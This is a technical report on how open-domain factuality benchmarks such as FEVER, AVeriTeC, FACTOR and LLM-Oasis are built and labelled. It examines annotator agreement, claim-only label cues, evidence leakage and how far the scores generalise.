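# Open-domain factuality benchmarks built from web sources: how they are made and how far their results hold

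## What a factuality benchmark measures and how its labels are made

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever a user gives it. If a user asks when a treaty came into force, the model will normally answer fluently whether or not the date is right. A factuality benchmark tests how often such answers are right. Its builders collect a set of questions or statements, decide what counts as correct, run systems on the set and publish a score.

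*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon of interest. For the benchmarks in this report, that phenomenon is factuality. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines factuality as a model's ability to produce content that follows factual information, which can be grounded in reliable sources such as dictionaries, Wikipedia or textbooks. The survey covers only undisputed facts and sets aside the minor errors in reliable sources. Benchmark builders cannot ignore such errors, because each of their verdicts rests on a source that may be wrong, out of date or incomplete.

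### Truth about the world and faithfulness to a document

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two situations in factuality research. In the first, the user gives the model a document or an image, and the answer has to stay within it. In the second, the user gives only a question, and the answer has to be correct about the world. The model may then answer closed-book, from what it learned in training, or consult an outside source such as the web.

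An answer can be true but inconsistent with the text a model was given, or false but consistent with its training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where the Games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document. In the second, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. That answer agrees with the training data but was wrong by the end of 2024.

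The word "hallucination" blurs this distinction. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that it once referred to text without support in the input, and that many authors now use it for any fluent statement that is false about the world. Bang and colleagues would keep it for conflicts with the input or the training data, and use "factuality" for correctness against an outside authority. Usage remains unsettled, but their distinction matters for labels because anyone with the document can check whether a text is faithful to it, while checking factuality requires a source of truth outside the model. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that such a source may be hard to define and may even be disputed.

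### Four choices behind every score

Builders of a factuality benchmark choose where its claims or questions come from, what unit to judge, who or what supplies the reference, and how to turn comparisons with that reference into a score. A claim is a single statement that someone can check and find true or false. The reference is the answer or evidence that a grader compares a model's output with, and the gold label is the verdict that the benchmark treats as correct.

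The **source corpus** is the collection of pages from which builders draw their claims or questions. In an open-domain benchmark, it is not confined to one subject. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) describes open-domain questions as potentially spanning all human knowledge, while *Conversational Question Answering* (2021) lists travel, restaurants and hospitals as typical closed domains. According to *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022), an open-domain system also isn't given a passage known to contain the answer. The answer may be in a large collection such as Wikipedia, spread over several documents, or missing altogether.

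A benchmark's evidence can come from different pages than its claims. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, had eleven language models answer them, and extracted 1,913 claims from the answers. Because web pages vary in reliability, they accepted evidence from only 1,397 domains, including government sites, newspapers and listed companies. They excluded two fact-checking sites because some pages already contain a fact-checker's verdict on the claim. A different list of domains could have led to different labels.

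Whether a claim is true can also depend on the date. For example, "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may be true in January and false in June. Niwa and colleagues attach a reference time to each label, normally the day they collected the evidence. They found that none of the earlier benchmarks in their comparison recorded a reference time for its gold labels.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Factuality of Large Language Models*, sort datasets by whether the answers are multiple choice, yes or no, a short phrase or list, or free-form text. Restricted formats are easy to grade, but a model can guess correctly (about half the time on yes/no questions), and the answers bear little resemblance to the paragraphs people ask models to write.

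A long answer can mix true and false statements, so benchmark builders usually break it into atomic claims, each of which contains one proposition and makes sense by itself. For example, "She won it again in 1911" can't be checked until someone specifies who she is and what she won. Niwa and colleagues used a language model to split sentences, replace pronouns with names, restore missing links of time and cause, add context, and revise any claims that still could not be verified. Mistakes at this stage change the claims that labellers judge.

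A plain percentage of true claims also gives every claim the same weight. If a user asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a false statement that callers normally pay a fee makes the answer itself wrong, whereas a false aside about hospital charges does less damage. Niwa and colleagues had people mark which claims answered the question directly so that those claims could be scored separately.

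For a short question, the builder can write down the answer before any model runs. This is not possible for an open-ended question, because thousands of different biographies of the same scientist could all be accurate, and no one can list them beforehand. Wang and colleagues, in the 2024 survey, name this lack of a definitive gold answer as an obstacle to automatic scoring. A person or a program therefore has to check what the model wrote.

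Niwa and colleagues paid three professional annotators to label the claims. For each claim, the annotators read the same set of up to ten web pages, chose "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and recorded the passage they relied on. The work cost about $7.50 per claim. When the team merged the three verdicts, a "supported" or "refuted" verdict overrode any number of "not enough information" verdicts because it was based on a specific passage. If one annotator found a supporting passage and two found nothing, the gold label became "supported", whereas a simple majority vote would have produced "not enough information". The team had good reason for this rule, since annotators can easily overlook a passage, but the labels depend on that choice.

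The simplest scoring rule accepts an answer only if it matches the reference word for word. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. In 17.1%, a language model graded the answers, which allows "the French capital" to be accepted for "Paris". Both methods measure agreement with the reference, which is the same as correctness only when the reference is correct.

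For long answers, the usual score is the percentage of claims that are true. *OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from ordinary question answering, where a response full of true statements gets no credit if it lacks the right answer. Factuality evaluation checks whether the statements agree with world knowledge, even when some are irrelevant. Used alone, the percentage of true claims therefore rewards caution, because a model that writes one safe sentence scores 100%. Benchmark builders also have to decide how to score "I don't know". Wang, Liu and colleagues class it as non-factual but not hallucinated, and a scoring rule may count it as an error, leave it out or give it its own category.

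### Scoring models and scoring fact-checkers

The term "factuality benchmark" covers two kinds of test. One scores language models on their answers to questions. The other scores fact-checkers, which are systems that take a claim, look for evidence and return a verdict. The claims in a fact-checking test already have gold labels, usually from people, and the score measures how often the fact-checker's verdicts match those labels. A high score on a fact-checking test is not evidence that the models that wrote the claims were accurate.

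Evaluations of language models and evaluations of fact-checkers are easy to confuse because they use some of the same data and software. *OpenFactCheck* describes a typical fact-checker as having a component that extracts claims from a text, another that retrieves relevant passages from the web or a database, and a verifier that uses those passages to decide whether each claim is true. Wang and colleagues built one module to score language models, with 6,480 questions from seven existing datasets, and a separate module to score fact-checkers, with four datasets of model responses that have human labels. Three of those four share their origin with datasets in the question set.

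The two kinds of test also depend on each other. When a language model's answers are long and there is no reference answer, a fact-checker often grades them automatically. If the checker misses false claims, the model's score rises even though its answers are no better. Checkers therefore need to be tested against human labels, so the quality of those labels matters too.

### Objectivity and generalisation

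A label is objective to the degree that it depends on the evidence and a stated rule, and not on who applied them. McHugh gives two medical examples in a 2012 guide to agreement statistics for medical researchers. Two observers will rarely disagree about whether a patient survived sepsis, but a record of how red the skin is around a wound depends partly on who was looking. Factual claims vary in the same way. Two people with the same almanac will agree on the height of a mountain, but may well disagree about whether a politician "largely" kept a promise.

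Written guidelines can narrow the gap. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes a prescriptive approach, in which annotators apply a single view set out in the guidelines. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. Some disagreement remains even with good guidelines, and it is useful to separate it from label errors, which are gold labels that are wrong. *VariErr NLI* (2024) attempts this for judgments about how one sentence bears on another. Four annotators gave labels with written explanations, then reviewed their own and each other's. The study counts a label as an error when the people who gave it no longer accept any of their explanations for it. This method can catch slips, but not mistakes that the annotators still believe are correct.

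Generalisation is the degree to which a score predicts results on claims, formats, dates or models outside the benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of testing language models on questions from an exam that forbids calculators. Such exams use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so the scores would not predict performance on larger numbers. Any benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and the way builders choose the sample limits what the score can mean. This is true of convenience sampling, such as reusing an available dataset, and of adversarial selection, which keeps only the questions that chosen models answered wrongly.

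Comparing benchmarks is one way to check whether their results generalise. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that if two independently built benchmarks measure the same ability well, their scores should correlate strongly. A weak correlation means that at least one of them is measuring something else, but it doesn't show which one.

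### Cohen's kappa

The standard evidence for objectivity is agreement between labellers who work independently. Raw percentages flatter them, because two people who both answer "true" most of the time will often coincide by luck. In 1960 the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed share of items on which the two agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

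Suppose two people label 100 claims. They agree on 90, and each calls 85 of them true.

| | Second person: true | Second person: false | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First person: true | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| First person: false | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would have said "true" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of the claims and both "false" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. In the table, at least one of the two called 20 claims false, and they agreed on only half of those. Correct labels on these claims matter most in a factuality benchmark.

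If each person had called 50 claims true, the same 90 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.80. Lopsided labels therefore lower kappa, and they are common in factuality work. In all four labelled datasets that *OpenFactCheck* uses, true items outnumber false ones by more than two and a half to one. McHugh cites a laboratory comparison in which observers agreed on 94.2% of samples but kappa was only 0.555, and advises researchers to report both figures. Kappa's correction for chance also assumes that labellers guess independently and at fixed rates, which trained annotators seldom do.

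The example's 0.61 is the lowest value that a common scale calls "substantial" agreement, while McHugh regards anything under 0.60 as inadequate. James notes that no set of thresholds is universally accepted and urges authors to report confidence intervals. The formula in McHugh gives a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.84 for the example, so a hundred claims are too few to tell whether these two people agree fairly well or almost perfectly.

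Even a kappa of 1 would not prove the labels correct. Two people who trust the same mistaken web page or follow the same careless guideline will agree and both be wrong. Cohen observed that there is typically no criterion for the correctness of such judgments. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a group of examples that annotators had unanimously labelled "consistent", although 37.9% of them were "inconsistent" in both the original and the gold labels. The paper attributes this to inattention, and several annotators can be inattentive to the same example.

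What the second annotator sees also affects what agreement between annotators shows. To validate their labels, Niwa and colleagues had two more annotators judge 50 claims again, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. These annotators were given each claim with the passage behind the original verdict, so their agreement is good evidence that the passage had been read correctly. It doesn't show whether a new search would have found a better passage or one that contradicted the original. Testing that would require annotators who start from the claim alone.

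## FEVER: claims written by people from Wikipedia

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) released *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims for testing automated fact-checkers. The Fake News Challenge, an automatic claim-checking contest that fifty teams entered in 2017, had a dataset of 300 claims. Systems tested on FEVER have to find evidence in Wikipedia before they judge a claim. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, still call this two-stage sequence the dominant approach in the field.

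### From a Wikipedia sentence to a labelled claim

FEVER's source corpus is a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages, and trained annotators used them to write claims that each stated a single fact about the page's subject. The annotators also saw the opening sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to. This let them write claims that were less trivial to verify than simple paraphrases without drawing freely on their own knowledge, which would have produced many claims that could not be checked against Wikipedia alone. For example, given a sentence listing India's neighbours and the opening of the page on China, an annotator could write that India borders the world's most populous country.

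The annotators then altered their claims in up to six ways. The guidelines illustrate them with the claim that Barack Obama toured the UK:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK |
| Substitute something similar | Obama visited France |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner |
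| Make more specific | Obama made a state visit to London |
| Make more general | Obama visited a country in the EU |

An altered claim could be true, false or impossible to check, so labelling was a separate task. In early trials, most annotators struggled to do more than add "not", so the team supplied more examples and made the interface highlight any alteration that contained the word.

The labellers knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They read the introductions of that page and of the pages it linked to, could add any other Wikipedia page, and chose "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For the first two verdicts, they also recorded the sentences that justified the verdict. The team avoided the words "true" and "false" because it did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. It advised labellers to spend no more than two or three minutes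 on a claim. At that pace, labelling every claim once could take more than 9,000 hours.

### Agreement and missed evidence

To measure agreement, Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 claims. Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two labellers, was 0.684. Strict rules helped the annotators agree. Under these rules, "Shakira is Canadian" is labelled "not enough information" when the evidence only calls her a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships. The annotators added their own rules as cases came up, such as that someone who has won five Academy Awards has also won three. They treated words like "many" and "famous" as ambiguous, and the team excluded 6.63% of the claims as too vague. Such rules raise agreement partly by removing claims that people would disagree about.

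The researchers checked 227 examples themselves and found only four wrong verdicts. The recorded evidence was incomplete, however. For 1% of the data, expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The regular annotators had found only 72.36% of the sentences in the experts' set, though 95.42% of the sentences they had recorded were in it. Many of the omissions were harmless. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film credits.

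Evidence that annotators missed still affects scores, because FEVER credits a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the system also returns a complete set of recorded evidence. The team's baseline system scored 31.87% under this rule and 50.91% when only the verdict counted. Among 961 of its answers marked wrong, 21.85% included valid evidence that the annotators had missed. For the first public competition on the dataset, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), the organisers labelled the new evidence that entrants' systems had found and added it to the test set. This correction depends on systems finding the missing sentences, and it does less for claims that a hurried labeller marked "not enough information" after overlooking the one relevant page.

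### Verdicts from the claim alone

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether doing well on FEVER requires the evidence, as it should. They trained BERT, a language model that researchers often adapted for classification, on only FEVER's claims and labels. On the development set, where each label applies to a third of the claims, BERT chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 69.7% for NSMN, a leading system that did use the evidence.

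Most of the explanation lay in the wording. Schuster and colleagues scored how closely each two-word phrase *w* was tied to a label *l*:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that carry the label, and p(l) is the label's overall share. Multiplying by p(w, l), how often the two occur together, keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. The top phrase for "refuted" was "did not", which carried that label in 83% of its occurrences in the training claims and 90% in the development claims. For "refused to" the figures were 87% and 97%. Annotators who had to turn a true statement into a false one often used a negation in both sets. A classifier could therefore learn this pattern from the training claims and use it to improve its score on the development claims.

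BERT had also been pretrained on Wikipedia, so it might already have learned some of the answers. To estimate how much such knowledge contributed, the researchers trained an older classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, which suggests that this kind of knowledge added only a few points.

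They then built a test set in which the cues were useless. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that had the same label but stated the opposite fact. Crossing the two pairs gives four combinations, as in this example about the basketball player Magic Johnson:

| Claim | Evidence: he played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Evidence: he played for the Giants and no other team |
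|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | Refuted (the original pair) | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | Supported | Refuted |

A classifier that has learned to answer "refuted" whenever a claim contains "did not" gets one of the two cells in the first row right and the other wrong. Every claim appears once with each label, so no method that ignores the evidence can score above 50%.

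The full symmetric test set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. Two people labelled 285 of them and matched the intended labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88, so the pairs did not confuse human readers. Three classifiers that read both claim and evidence did far worse on the new pairs than on FEVER's ordinary "supported" and "refuted" claims. NSMN fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, BERT from 86.2% to 58.3%, and ESIM from 80.8% to 55.9%.

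Wording may explain only part of the drop. The new evidence is invented, and a model that has learned the facts of Johnson's career may rely on them instead of a sentence placing him with the Giants. When Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims that broke the pattern, BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose only to 61.6%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) compares several later corrections, and the best reached 66.25% on the symmetric set and 84.46% on the ordinary one.

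Classifiers can score well from claims alone and still make use of evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 61.5% on FEVER from claims alone and 88.93% with evidence. But an ordinary FEVER score does not show how much of a system's success comes from reading the evidence. FEVER's evidence rule is only a partial safeguard, since a system could find the right sentences by matching words and still base its verdict on the phrasing of the claim.

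### AVeriTeC: claims that fact-checkers had already examined

One remedy is to use real claims instead of asking people to invent false ones. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses claims from speeches, articles and social media posts that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. The dataset began with 8,000 English-language fact-checking articles and ended with 4,568 claims, fact-checked by 50 organisations.

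One annotator extracted each claim and added missing context, such as the country in "we have 21 million unemployed". A second annotator read the fact-checking article, reconstructed its reasoning as questions with answers from web pages, and gave a verdict. A third saw only the claim, questions and answers, and gave another verdict. If the verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the last two steps, and if those verdicts differed too, the team dropped the claim. About a quarter of the surviving claims needed this second round. A fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers claims that sources disagree about and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out. The annotation cost €40,835, or about €9 per claim kept.

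To measure agreement in AVeriTeC, a second group of annotators repeated the question-and-answer step for 100 claims. The headline kappa of 0.619 is "free-marginal", meaning it sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, here 0.25, however unevenly people use them. It implies that annotators gave the same verdict about 71% of the time, since (0.71 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) is roughly 0.62. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for most labels being "refuted", was 0.503. This is the figure to compare with FEVER's 0.684, although AVeriTeC has an extra label and harder claims.

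Both AVeriTeC figures probably overstate how reliable the labels are. The sample came from the finished dataset, after the team had dropped claims that produced repeated disagreement. The second group also repeated a step that starts from the professional fact-checker's article, so their verdicts were not fully independent of the first group's.

### Keeping later evidence out

A web search, unlike a search of a fixed copy of Wikipedia, can return a published fact-check of the claim being tested. A system that relies on fact-checks would be little help with a new rumour. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave annotators a search bar restricted to pages published before the claim and forbade them to cite the fact-checking article. They also split the dataset by date, so the test claims are later than the training claims.

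They describe this protection as approximate. When annotators could not find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-checking article, which might be several days later. Google's publication dates are also estimates. In the development set, about 6% of the answers came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

A larger leak occurred in a 2024 competition. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, added 1,215 newer test claims and gave entrants a store of web pages for each claim, so nobody had to pay for searches. Because of an error in date formats, the store included pages published after some of the new claims, including fact-checks of those claims. The average score was 0.27 on the old test claims and 0.30 on the new ones. The organisers doubted that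 the leak had favoured any group of entrants, because the rankings barely changed and one system that ran its own Google searches also improved. They have since released a corrected store.

Dividing the data by date was also meant to ensure that language models had not read about the test claims in training. This works only for models whose training data end before the test period. The original test claims run to December 2021 and the newer ones to August 2023, so the split no longer ensures this for current models.

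### What the choice of claims leaves out

Fact-checkers pick claims that seem worth a journalist's time, and these tend to be false or misleading. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to compensate by taking every claim marked true within their two-year window and only a random selection of the rest. Even so, 62.0% of the original test claims are refuted and 25.5% supported. The dataset contains few of the ordinary true statements that fill an encyclopedia entry or a chatbot's answer. It also leaves out rumours that no organisation investigated and claims checked only in languages other than English. The team also removed predictions, opinions and claims that depend on images or video. Of the 4,568 claims, 1,937 mainly concern the United States.

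The imbalance makes accuracy hard to interpret. On the development set, a program that always answered "refuted" would be right 61.0% of the time. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results on that set for several systems. The best scored 75.2% using evidence, about 14 points higher than always answering "refuted". GPT-4o scored 53.2% without evidence.

Systems do worst on rare labels. The winner of the 2024 competition earned credit on 73% of refuted claims, but on only 12% of those labelled "not enough evidence" and 19% of those with conflicting evidence. Human evaluators also judged a sample of the evidence that the competing systems retrieved. When the evaluators found the evidence insufficient for a verdict, the systems had still answered "refuted" 60.3% of the time.

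### Cues, memory and evidence in real claims

AVeriTeC avoids the fault that Schuster and colleagues found in FEVER, because nobody wrote its claims to fit a label. Its annotators also drew on 2,989 web domains rather than Wikipedia alone. In FEVER, 87% of claims need only a single Wikipedia page, according to research cited in *CFEVER* (2024).

Labels can be predictable from the claim alone even when the claims are real. Usmanova and colleagues tested this on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media. Without any evidence, a classifier labelled 61.8% of the claims correctly and beat the top two systems from AVeriTeC's 2025 competition, which retrieved evidence. The researchers suspect that the wording of these claims correlates with their labels, as in FEVER, though poor retrieval also hurt the evidence-based systems.

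The original AVeriTeC paper includes only a weak test of whether a model can predict verdicts without evidence. A BERT model given only the claims had a macro-F1 of 0.17. Macro-F1 combines, for each label, the share of a system's verdicts that are right with the share of cases it finds, then averages across labels. Answering "refuted" every time would score about 0.19, so the low result may mean only that the classifier worked badly.

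The claim-only test is harder to interpret with newer models because they retain so much from training. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that every model it tested beat chance from the claim alone on three datasets, including FEVEROUS, an extension of FEVER to tables. The paper attributes this to knowledge from training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) treats such knowledge as an ability worth measuring. On AVeriTeC claims, GPT-4.1 scored 76.7 out of 100 without retrieval, ahead of the much smaller Phi-4-mini with retrieved pages, at 72.0. GPT-4.1 may have drawn on the underlying facts or the published fact-checks from its training data, or on the wording of the claims. The score alone doesn't show which, and each would have different implications for how well the model handles new claims.

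Evidence that annotators missed was already a problem in FEVER, and it became harder to handle on the open web. AVeriTeC originally compared a system's questions and answers with the annotators' by word overlap, and gave no credit for a verdict if the match scored below 0.25. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied this measure to two sets of human annotations of the same claims, the average was 0.22, below that threshold. For example, one annotator judged South Africa's level of drinking by its rank among African countries, and another by litres per person. In the 2024 competition, the automatic score had almost no correlation (0.005) with human ratings of how well a system's evidence covered the reference evidence. One system's evidence contradicted the reference figures but still scored highly because the wording was similar. The 2025 competition switched to a language model for the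 comparison, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes.

Researchers still build on FEVER and AVeriTeC but object to their limits. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) criticise both for relying on manual work, which keeps them small and largely English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses AVeriTeC's labels but faults both datasets for supplying clean, complete evidence, which a fact-checker cannot count on in practice.

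Success on AVeriTeC also transfers poorly. Usmanova and colleagues ran the winner of the 2025 competition, AIC CTU, and the runner-up, SANCTUARY, on AVeriTeC and three other datasets, using AVeriTeC's original word-overlap score:

| Dataset | AIC CTU | SANCTUARY |
|---|---:|---:|
| AVeriTeC | 0.536 | 0.220 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.390 | 0.490 |
| ClimateCheck (social media claims) | 0.000 | 0.460 |
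| ClimateFEVER (climate claims, Wikipedia evidence) | 0.149 | 0.325 |

The winner led only on the dataset from its own competition. AIC CTU probably scored zero on ClimateCheck because its indexing method did not scale to the dataset's 394,000 scientific abstracts. The score also fits the other datasets poorly because, unlike AVeriTeC, they have no reference questions and answers. On verdict accuracy alone, SANCTUARY still led on SciFact, by 70.2% to 56.6%, but AIC CTU led on ClimateFEVER by less than half a point.

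## FACTOR: true and false statements generated from a corpus

Paying people to write and label claims limits the size of a benchmark. AVeriTeC, for example, cost about €9 per claim kept. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automatic alternative called FACTOR (Factual Assessment via Corpus TransfORmation), which scores language models rather than the fact-checking systems that FEVER and AVeriTeC score. FACTOR takes true sentences from a source corpus and uses a language model to write false versions of them. The model under evaluation passes an item if it gives the true sentence a higher probability than any of the false ones.

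Cost was one motive for FACTOR. Muhlgay and colleagues also object that scoring a model by the percentage of true claims in its own writing mostly tests facts it is likely to mention, so rare facts barely affect the score. If the benchmark's builders choose the sentences instead, every model is tested on the same facts, including those it would seldom mention.

### From a sentence to a test item

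The team took one sentence of at least ten words from each document as the true completion and used all the text before it as the prefix. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, then wrote false completions with five types of error. The paper illustrates these errors with an article about a man named Donne, who became the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. In the true completion, he finishes his term and becomes Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985.

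| Error type | What the false completion states |
|---|---|
| Entity | He became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1985 |
| Predicate | He declined the position of Chief Justice |
| Circumstance | He became Chief Justice in 1987 |
| Coreference | "She" became Chief Justice after "her" term |
| Link | He became Chief Justice before completing his term |

InstructGPT had to write out each edit, such as "his" to "her", before the new sentence, which encouraged small changes. Two automatic filters then removed candidates. The first used a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It normally kept a candidate only if the model gave a probability above 0.6 that the candidate contradicted the original. That threshold would have removed 87.5% of the coreference errors, so the team lowered it to 0.3 for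 that error type. The second filter used the language model GPT-2 Small to remove sentences that read much less naturally than the original. The team then picked three of the remaining candidates for each item, with different error types where possible.

### Scoring by probability

For a completion *c* that follows a prefix *t*, the score is

S(c) = log p(c | t) / |c|

where p(c | t) is the probability that the evaluated model gives the whole sentence and |c| is the sentence's length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Each extra token lowers the total, so without the division long sentences would tend to lose because of their length. The model gets the item right if the true completion has the highest score of the four. Guessing would give 25%.

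Here is how the rule works on the Donne example, with invented log-probabilities:

| Completion | Tokens | Total log-probability | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Became Chief Justice in 1985 (true) | 20 | −36.0 | −1.80 |
| Became Chief Justice in 1987 | 20 | −36.8 | −1.84 |
| Declined the position | 23 | −43.7 | −1.90 |
| Became Chief Justice before completing his term | 20 | −39.0 | −1.95 |

The true sentence scores highest, so the model passes. The closest false sentence differs only in the year, and the gap of 0.8 in total log-probability means that the model rates 1985 about 2.2 times as likely as 1987 (e^0.8 ≈ 2.2). If the total for the 1987 sentence had been −35.8, the model would have failed the item, even if the true sentence had scored far above the other two. A model can pass even if it would write 1984 when generating text freely, because 1984 is not among the options.

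### Three corpora

Muhlgay and colleagues built three versions of the benchmark and had people check a sample of the false completions in each.

| Version | Source | Items | False completions checked | Contradict the original | Fluent | Self-consistent | Best model score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wiki | Wikipedia | 2,994 | 414 | 97.6% | 94.0% | 87.4% | 58.0% |
| News | Reuters articles | 1,036 | 300 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 68.1% |
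| Expert | Expert-curated questions and answers | 236 | 240 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 83.8% | 55.9% |

These checks are encouraging, but errors accumulate because each item has three false completions. If 2.4% of the Wiki completions fail to contradict the original and these failures are independent, about 7% of items contain at least one such completion. A model can also rule out a completion that contradicts itself without knowing the facts, as when a couple marry in 2010 and divorce in 2009. The paper gives no kappa for the checks, so it is unclear how closely a second group of annotators would have agreed with the first.

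The team tested 17 models ranging from 110 million to 66 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. None of the models had trained on the benchmark's documents, so they had to rely on related training material or on clues in the prefix. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that such clues explain the higher scores on news, where the start of an article often describes the event in question.

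The researchers also tried retrieval on Wiki-FACTOR. They used a keyword search to find related Wikipedia passages, excluding the articles under test, and placed these passages before the prefix. This raised the score of every model they tried it on.

A model's FACTOR score on one corpus is a poor guide to how it will rank on another. In the original tests, the OPT family led on news and the GPT-Neo family on Wikipedia. The reversal is larger among the newer models that Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) tested in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. LLaMA-65B scored 72.1% on Wiki and 62.8% on News, while the much smaller Mistral-7B scored 60.6% and 75.9%. Mistral-7B is more recent and may have been trained on some of the news articles.

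### Probability and free writing

Before FACTOR, researchers often used perplexity as a stand-in for factuality. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of a text from the ones before it, and lower is better. It reflects grammar and style as well as facts. On Wikipedia text, perplexity and FACTOR accuracy usually ranked models similarly, but GPT-J-6B had slightly better perplexity than OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6) and lower accuracy on Wiki-FACTOR (53.5% against 57.7%).

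Muhlgay and colleagues used this pair to test which measure better predicts what models write. For each model, they took 100 pairs of true and false completions that the model had ranked correctly and 100 that it had ranked wrongly. They gave the model the prefix and the sentence up to the point where the two completions diverged, such as "After completing his term, he", and sampled three continuations. Annotators then marked each continuation as true, false or neutral about the fact in question.

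Excluding neutral continuations, 38.8% of OPT-66B's continuations were true, compared with 24.8% of GPT-J-6B's. These figures weight the two groups of pairs by how common they are in Wiki-FACTOR. FACTOR scores had therefore shown which model wrote more factual text, while perplexity had not. OPT-66B's continuations were also true more often after pairs it had ranked correctly (46.6%) than after the others (4.6%).

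This is good evidence that FACTOR measures something relevant to free writing, but it comes from only two models, one eleven times the size of the other. Passing an item is also much easier than writing the fact. Even on pairs that OPT-66B ranked correctly, 24.5% of its continuations were false, 21.4% were true, and the rest were neutral. Overall, more than half of both models' continuations were neutral, which supports the team's argument that free writing leaves many facts untested.

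### LLM-Oasis: falsified claims on a larger scale

FACTOR's 4,266 items are enough to compare models but too few to train a fact-checker. Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2024), in *Truth or Mirage?*, built a much larger dataset, LLM-Oasis, for that purpose. They took a five-sentence passage from each of 81,275 popular Wikipedia pages and used a single prompt to have GPT-4 list the passage's claims, falsify one, paraphrase the passage, and rewrite the paraphrase to include the false claim. In one example, Einstein's theory of relativity becomes his theory of quantum mechanics. This produced 681,201 claims and 81,275 pairs of true and false texts for about $2,000 in GPT-4 fees, or roughly 2.5 cents a passage, not counting the cost of having people check the output.

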